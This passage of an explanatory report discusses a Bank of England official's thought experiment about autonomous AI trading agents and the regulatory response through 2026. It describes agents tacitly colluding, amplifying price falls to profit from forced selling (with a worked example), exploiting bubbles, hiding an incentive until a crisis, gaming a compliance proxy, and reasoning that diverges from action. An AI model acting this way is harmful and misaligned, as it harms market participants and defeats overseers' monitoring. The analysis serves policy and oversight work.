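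In a market, Flo might deliberately make a rival's large orders lose money while the rival was still learning, so that it learned to trade cautiously. In Dou and colleagues' high-noise market, noise has the same effect by chance. Hall says such interactions can change an agent's reward function, but a rival trained to maximise profit would still be maximising profit. The interactions would instead change its reaction function, so a firm that tested its agent only before deployment could miss the problem.

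### Making a shock worse

Hall's last worry is that Flo might learn that unstable markets offer the biggest profits, and then amplify any shock. Colluding agents trade less than competing ones, so we can infer little about this amplification from evidence of collusion.

Flo can profit from amplifying a price fall if doing so forces other funds to sell. Suppose, for illustration, that each million shares sold lowers the price by 1 and each million bought raises it by 1. Bad news has just taken the price from 100 to 95. Flo borrows 2 million shares and sells them at an average of 94, pushing the price down to 93. If nobody else reacts, buying the shares back returns the price to 95 at an average cost of 94, so Flo makes nothing. But if other funds have loss limits at 93 and have to sell 3 million shares, the price falls to 90. Flo then buys back its shares at an average of 91, making 6 million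 and leaving the price at 92 instead of 95.

Flo needs to be large enough to push the price down to the other funds' limits. If it could sell only 1 million shares, the price would fall only to 94 and Flo would earn nothing. It also needs other traders who will sell as the price falls, and enough experience to predict that they will.

That experience may be hard to get. In Tran and Yu's pricing game, the LLMs could have earned more by answering an undercutting rival with a costly price war. They tried this only 5 to 23 times in about 40,000 opportunities, and never learned it. When the researchers forced price wars during the same small model's training, it learned the strategy in every run. An agent that has encountered few crises is therefore unlikely to discover a complicated way of exploiting one, unless its makers simulate many or it can plan ahead.

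*AI Trading in Financial Markets* (Goldstein, 2026) describes an experiment with agents that can plan ahead. When an asset's value rose, the agents bought together and pushed its price up further than the news justified. Momentum traders, who buy because a price is rising, followed them. The agents then sold at the momentum traders' expense as the price fell back.

This kind of coordination is harder than holding back. As Dou (2026) explains in *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning*, each agent has a reason to abandon the plan once a large bubble has formed, and if no large bubble forms, the others have little way to punish an agent that defects. The agents solved both problems without communicating, by using a more elaborate set of price triggers. They learned to create and exploit bubbles when momentum trading was strong.

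This experiment supports Hall's basic claim that profit-seeking agents can learn to amplify a shock. Goldstein thinks such findings should carry over well to real markets because algorithms, unlike human subjects, don't know they are in an experiment. But the researchers chose who else was in the market, and real momentum traders who kept losing money this way would eventually run out of money or change their strategy. The experiment also doesn't test Hall's suggestion that an agent could behave normally for years and reveal its incentive to amplify shocks only when one hits.

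Price-trigger strategies can also enlarge a price move. After the 2.5% order in Dou and colleagues' low-noise market, the price moved further from its usual level in the next period than it had during the shock. This was less harmful than it sounds because the agents were punishing each other by trading harder on accurate information, which brings prices closer to fair value.

### Market abuse rules and a constitution for Flo

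Human traders can also profit by making a shock worse, and Hall notes that the FCA deals with this through its market abuse rules. The UK's Market Abuse Regulation defines manipulation largely by its effects. An order can break the rules if it is likely to give a misleading signal about supply, demand or price, or to keep a price at an artificial level, unless the trader had a legitimate reason and followed accepted market practice. The FCA can fine a firm without proving that anyone intended to manipulate the market, although a criminal conviction requires a guilty state of mind.

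So a firm can't escape the rules just because Flo has no intentions, but it may still be hard to tell whether Flo has broken them. A trader who sells because she expects forced selling can place the same orders as one who sells to cause it. Investigators can ask a human trader for her reasons or read her messages, but a network trained only to maximise profit may leave no comparable evidence.

Tacit collusion is even harder to bring under these rules, because an agent that trades less doesn't send an obviously false signal. Competition law may not help either. According to Dou and colleagues, US enforcers look for communication or shared intent, and the agents in their study don't communicate or share an intent.

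As a remedy, Hall proposes training Flo on the regulatory rule book. He takes the idea from a 2022 paper by the AI company Anthropic, in which a language model judged its own answers against a written "constitution" and was then trained to follow it. Hall is cautiously optimistic because Anthropic reported less harmful behaviour and a better balance between harmlessness and helpfulness. He thinks regulators or trading venues could require something similar, though each firm would have to adapt it to its own models and keep reinforcing the rules so the agent didn't forget them.

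This is easier to do with an LLM than with the agent Hall describes. A network that has learned only from prices and orders can't read a rule book, so its developers would need another system to score its trades against the rules, and would have to include that score in its reward. Flo would then learn to raise this score, which is a proxy for following the rules, just as profit is a proxy for a healthy market. But even an LLM's written reasoning may be a poor guide to how it acts. Several models in Tran and Yu's pricing game wrote about price wars or retaliation, but only GPT-5.2 retaliated.

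A rule book could help most with conduct that the rules clearly prohibit, such as placing orders to create a false impression of demand. It would do less to prevent tacit collusion, because Flo could follow every rule and still learn to hold back from competing. Hall also wants firms to test whether an agent values compliance itself or merely avoids getting caught.

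## How regulators and commentators responded

Hall ended his speech with a programme of work for trading firms and their regulators, in case anyone did build a deep trading agent.

Hall wanted firms to test their agents in simulated markets alongside other agents, in addition to the extensive training and stop limits he had recommended for Val. He said managers should watch for erratic behaviour and act when they see it. He also wanted the FPC to track how the mix of traders was changing and what this meant for stability.

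Hall also proposed that every deep trading agent receive the rule-book training he had suggested for Flo. He said that if an agent behaved differently from how regulators had intended, the firm should correct the agent's training.

Hall's ideas on stress testing departed further from normal practice. In a conventional stress test, a regulator checks whether a bank or fund would survive certain shocks, and can usually estimate the results for shocks in between. If a portfolio loses £4 million when share prices fall by 10% and £8 million when they fall by 20%, it will probably lose about £6 million when they fall by 15%. A neural network may behave less smoothly, buying shares after a fall of 10% or 20% but selling heavily after a fall of 15%. Hall therefore wanted testers to search for scenarios that cause an agent to fail, as researchers did with the panda photograph. He also wanted them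 to look for any hidden incentive to amplify shocks, and to keep testing in case the agent had lost what it learned in training or its rivals had changed its behaviour.

Hall doubted that AI trading agents needed new rules. Regulators already hold trading managers to standards of conduct, and he said managers would answer for their agents as they do for their human traders. This gives each firm a reason to watch its own agent, but it does little to stop many agents from selling at once. If a hundred agents each sell a few bonds for a sensible reason and the market crashes, there may be no manager to blame, so that part of the problem falls to the authorities.

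### First reactions

Reuters (2024) led its report with the danger that firms would use AI strategies that profit from increasing instability. The trade site Global Trading gave more prominence to Hall's warning that heads of trading would be responsible if anything went wrong. Its headline presented the speech as a warning from the Bank of England, although Hall had said he was speaking for himself.

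Lawyers read the speech as a reminder about governance. The law firm Ashurst told clients in its *Finance Regulatory Update* that Hall was repeating many concerns regulators had already raised about oversight. Regulation Tomorrow (2024), a legal blog, summarised the speech neutrally. Ashurst's comment is fair about managers' duties but fits Flo less well, because ordinary governance depends on someone at the firm recognising the problem, and Flo's managers might not.

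Published criticism of Hall's argument is scarce. Brown's complaint about the word "collusion" concerned the study Hall relied on, and later critics mostly faulted the Bank for moving too slowly. The scarcity of criticism is only weak evidence that Hall was right, because his thought experiment made no forecast and so left little to refute.

### The FPC takes up the argument

In April 2025, the FPC published its official analysis of AI in the Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus*. It cited Hall's speech, which had expressed his personal view as a committee member, for the idea that a market full of autonomous AI traders might process information more efficiently but be less resilient to shocks.

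The FPC also warned that trading models might learn that crises are profitable and act to make them more likely, or might collude without their managers knowing. Both risks closely resemble those in Hall's account of Flo, but the committee didn't cite him for either.

Hall had expected agents to become alike once firms agreed on the best design. The FPC added that this could also happen if many firms used the same few models from outside suppliers, or the same data. But it said AI might also improve risk management, so that price moves surprise fewer heavily indebted funds, and might let investment managers offer more customised portfolios, which would make investors' holdings less similar.

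Bank staff asked market contacts, including systematic hedge funds and firms that trade their own money, what trading firms were doing. These firms mostly built their own models, and no technique was generally better than the others. They mostly kept any neural networks inside rule-based systems with a person involved. Firms had not yet agreed on a best design, which is mildly reassuring about correlation between them.

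Some firms were experimenting with autonomous strategies but were short of data. A model that predicts a price has a clear target and, in busy markets, plenty of past examples to learn from. An autonomous trader must also decide when and how much to trade, allow for other traders' reactions, and stay within the firm's risk limits and the law. Learning all this takes far more data, and many markets don't have enough.

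In the Bank and FCA's 2024 survey, about half of the firms said they only partly understood the AI they used. The FPC connected this with the widespread use of models from outside suppliers. Hall's view of accountability requires managers to understand an agent better than a simplified explanation would allow, which is hard if another company built it.

The committee responded by monitoring the risks through surveys, conversations with firms and market data. It said it might later use incident reports or system-wide tests, and that if AI made trading much more correlated, the authorities might have to adjust their work on borrowing by funds. It proposed no new rules for trading agents. GlobalCapital criticised the Bank in the headline *Bank of England highlights risks of AI, but keeps being 'reactive'*.

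### The argument over "wait and see"

Parliament's Treasury Committee pressed the same point in an inquiry into AI in finance. Hall gave evidence on 15 October 2025 alongside officials from the Bank and the FCA (Treasury Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2025).

The journalist Les Commons, in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*, reported Hall as saying that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at present. Hall mentioned herding and closer links between important parts of the system, such as gilt trading, as possible future risks. If the Bank found a problem, it would usually talk to the firms first and then to regulators. He said the job for now was monitoring, including checking whether the Bank's own expectations were wrong.

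He was more willing to act on stress testing. According to QA Financial, he told MPs that AI-specific stress tests could be "extremely valuable" and suggested including AI scenarios in future market-wide tests.

MPs on the Treasury Committee published *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (2026) on 20 January 2026. They urged regulators to give up their "wait and see" approach and asked the Bank and the FCA to run AI-specific stress tests, as Insurance Journal's *Britain Needs ‘AI Stress Tests’ for Financial Services, Lawmakers Say* (2026) reported. They also wanted the FCA to explain by the end of 2026 how well senior managers must understand the AI systems they oversee. Hall's rule depends on such a standard, because managers can't know whether they have done enough without one.

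The Treasury responded by appointing two "AI Champions", from Starling Bank and Lloyds Banking Group, to help firms adopt AI safely, according to Claims Journal's *UK Lawmakers Call for AI Stress Tests on Banks as Risks Mount* (2026).

The Bank rejected the MPs' charge. In *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, Sarah Breeden (2026), its deputy governor for financial stability, listed years of surveys, guidance and meetings with firms. A group of outside experts was studying how AI could speed up contagion in markets, and the FPC had asked for more work on AI agents in trading and payments. She agreed that stress tests were valuable and cited Hall's evidence to MPs on this point, but she did not cite his 2024 speech.

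Breeden showed that the Bank had done a lot of work, but much of it was research, discussion or monitoring. The MPs had asked for tests that would prepare firms for a shock. Breeden said the Bank's analysis of AI scenarios would inform its wider stress tests, but she gave no date for testing firms' trading agents.

There is a case for waiting, because regulators have little to test if hardly any firms use such agents, and rules written too early may suit the wrong technology. The best argument against waiting, also in Breeden's letter, is that the risks would probably grow, "potentially rapidly", as firms adopted more advanced AI. Firms could then adopt agents faster than regulators can design tests for them.

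### From system-wide tests to simulated traders

When Hall gave his speech, the Bank was already running its first system-wide exploratory scenario, a stress test of how firms affect one another. Participants say how they would respond to an imagined shock, learn what the others would do, and then respond again.

Suppose ten funds each plan to raise cash by selling £1 billion of gilts, and each assumes the market can absorb its sale. In the next round they learn that £10 billion of gilts are for sale and that the price will be much lower than they expected. Some funds may now have to sell even more. Testing one fund at a time would not show the lower price or the further sales it may force.

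The method depends on people being able to say what they would do. It would work badly for a deep trading agent, because a manager who can't predict the agent can't reliably say how it would respond to a crisis. Testing the agent itself, or a copy of it, in a simulated market would be better.

The Bank of England is now experimenting with something close to this in *Project Logos*, a collaboration with the Bank for International Settlements (an organisation owned by central banks) and Germany's Bundesbank, launched in June 2026. The project puts LLMs in charge of investment portfolios in a simulated market and compares them with managers that follow fixed rules. The researchers want to know how the LLMs interpret information, divide up their money and respond to constraints, and when they are likely to make similar decisions.

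The comparison helps to separate the effect of the LLMs from that of the market around them. For example, a rule-based manager might always keep 60% of its money in shares and 40% in bonds. If it starts with £100 and share prices fall by 20%, its shares are worth £48 out of £88, or about 55%. To get back to 60%, it has to buy £4.80 of shares, which absorbs some of the selling. If LLMs in the same position sell, the researchers can attribute the difference to how the LLMs decide. But the result depends on the rule chosen. A manager whose rule was to sell when prices became volatile would amplify the fall, and the LLMs might look stabilising by comparison.

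The BIS lists the project as ongoing and gives no results on its project page, last updated in June 2026. The results will be more relevant to Val than to Flo, because managing a portfolio is close to value trading and correlated decisions are one of the project's main concerns. Collusion is not among its stated aims, and experiments on LLMs that researchers set up can't reveal a hidden incentive in an agent that a firm has trained.

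### Human oversight and market-wide kill switches

In *Agents of change*, Breeden (June 2026) set out how far AI agents might stretch the existing rules. She presented the exploratory scenario as useful experience for the Bank's new simulations. She said the question was now both whether each firm could use its models well and whether the system as a whole could observe and contain what those models did.

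She thought it unrealistic to rely on having a person involved in every decision an agent makes (a "human in the loop"). Hall wanted managers to monitor their agents, limit their risks and be able to switch them off, but he never asked for someone to approve every order. Speed is a problem even for this lighter oversight, because an agent that trades in milliseconds can do a lot of damage before anyone notices.

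Breeden raised the possibility of kill switches that would limit or stop trading across a whole market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. She compared them with circuit breakers, which pause trading after a large price move. Hall's kill switch belongs to one firm and stops only that firm's agent. If every agent is selling for a reason that looks sensible to its own manager, the managers might not use their switches. A market-wide switch doesn't depend on any manager deciding that her agent is at fault.

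The switch would also have drawbacks. A halt stops people who urgently need cash from selling, and traders who see one coming may rush to sell first. Agents that train in a market with a known trigger might learn to exploit it. Breeden suggested exploring the idea in simulations and didn't say who would operate the switch or what would set it off.

She also suggested that agents' objectives could include public policy goals. This would go further than Hall's idea of training agents on the rule book, because it could lead an agent to avoid making a crash worse even if no rule forbade it. But a firm that gave up profit for stability would lose out to rivals that didn't, so regulators would probably have to require all firms to include such goals.

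Breeden did not cite Hall's speech, despite the overlap. She concluded that more sophisticated systems of governance and accountability may be needed, whereas Hall had thought managers' existing duties might be enough. Lawyers at Burges Salmon thought her speech echoed what the FCA had said the week before.

### The position in November 2026

*The FCA has finally woken up to the AI revolution* (Salem, 2026) described the Mills Review, which the FCA had commissioned, as a move away from a hands-off approach to AI agents that make financial decisions. In October, Nikhil Rathi, the FCA's chief executive and a member of the FPC, said that the pace of change in AI had magnified the risks of volatility, concentration and market abuse, according to Investment Week's *FCA chief* (2026).

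Figures from the Bank and the FCA that month showed that agents were common in finance but usually had limited freedom. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reported that 80% of firms answering the full survey used agents to support decisions that people controlled. Agents could act within set restrictions at 46% of firms, with conditional autonomy at 22%, and with broad autonomy at 2%. The percentages add up to more than 100 because a firm could use several kinds of agent.

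The last figure is a share of firms, so it isn't comparable with the 2% in the 2024 survey, which was a share of AI uses. The new figures also cover all of finance, so an agent with conditional autonomy might be handling customer complaints rather than trading. In June, Breeden had said that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, although this could change quickly.

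Hall returned to the subject in November. Jakubowski (2026), in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, reported on the 12th that Hall had warned that autonomous agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity, meaning other traders' willingness to buy and sell. His 2024 speech had already covered the first two risks at length and mentioned the third as an effect of collusion, but he was now speaking after a wave of firms had started using AI agents.

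Two weeks later, the FPC said in the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) that recent incidents had shown how hard it is to align and control AI agents, both individually and in groups. It linked these developments most directly to cyber and operational risks, and to firms' growing dependence on the same technologies and suppliers.

The FPC also described a recent case of amplification in the bond market. Hedge funds that had borrowed heavily were following similar strategies in several countries' government bonds, and their selling appeared to have helped push up French borrowing costs, though the effect on gilts was limited. Hall remembered the same combination of borrowing and similar trades from 1998.

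According to Business Quarter, the FPC still thought firms made only limited use of agents in the most important parts of the financial system, but it wanted safeguards to grow with the agents' powers. It warned that agents reacting to similar information could move deposits and investments quickly enough to leave banks and regulators less time to respond, even if every agent worked as intended. This extends Hall's concern from traders to ordinary savers. If millions of people let agents move their money to the safest or best-paying account, a rumour about a bank could drain its deposits before its managers could reassure anyone.

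Hall's rule about responsibility also doesn't fully cover agents used by savers. A trading firm has a manager who chose the agent and can switch it off. But a saver who uses a technology company's agent may not know how it works, and the company may never see the order the agent sends to the bank. The FPC said it was still unclear who would be liable and who would compensate the customer if such a transaction went wrong.
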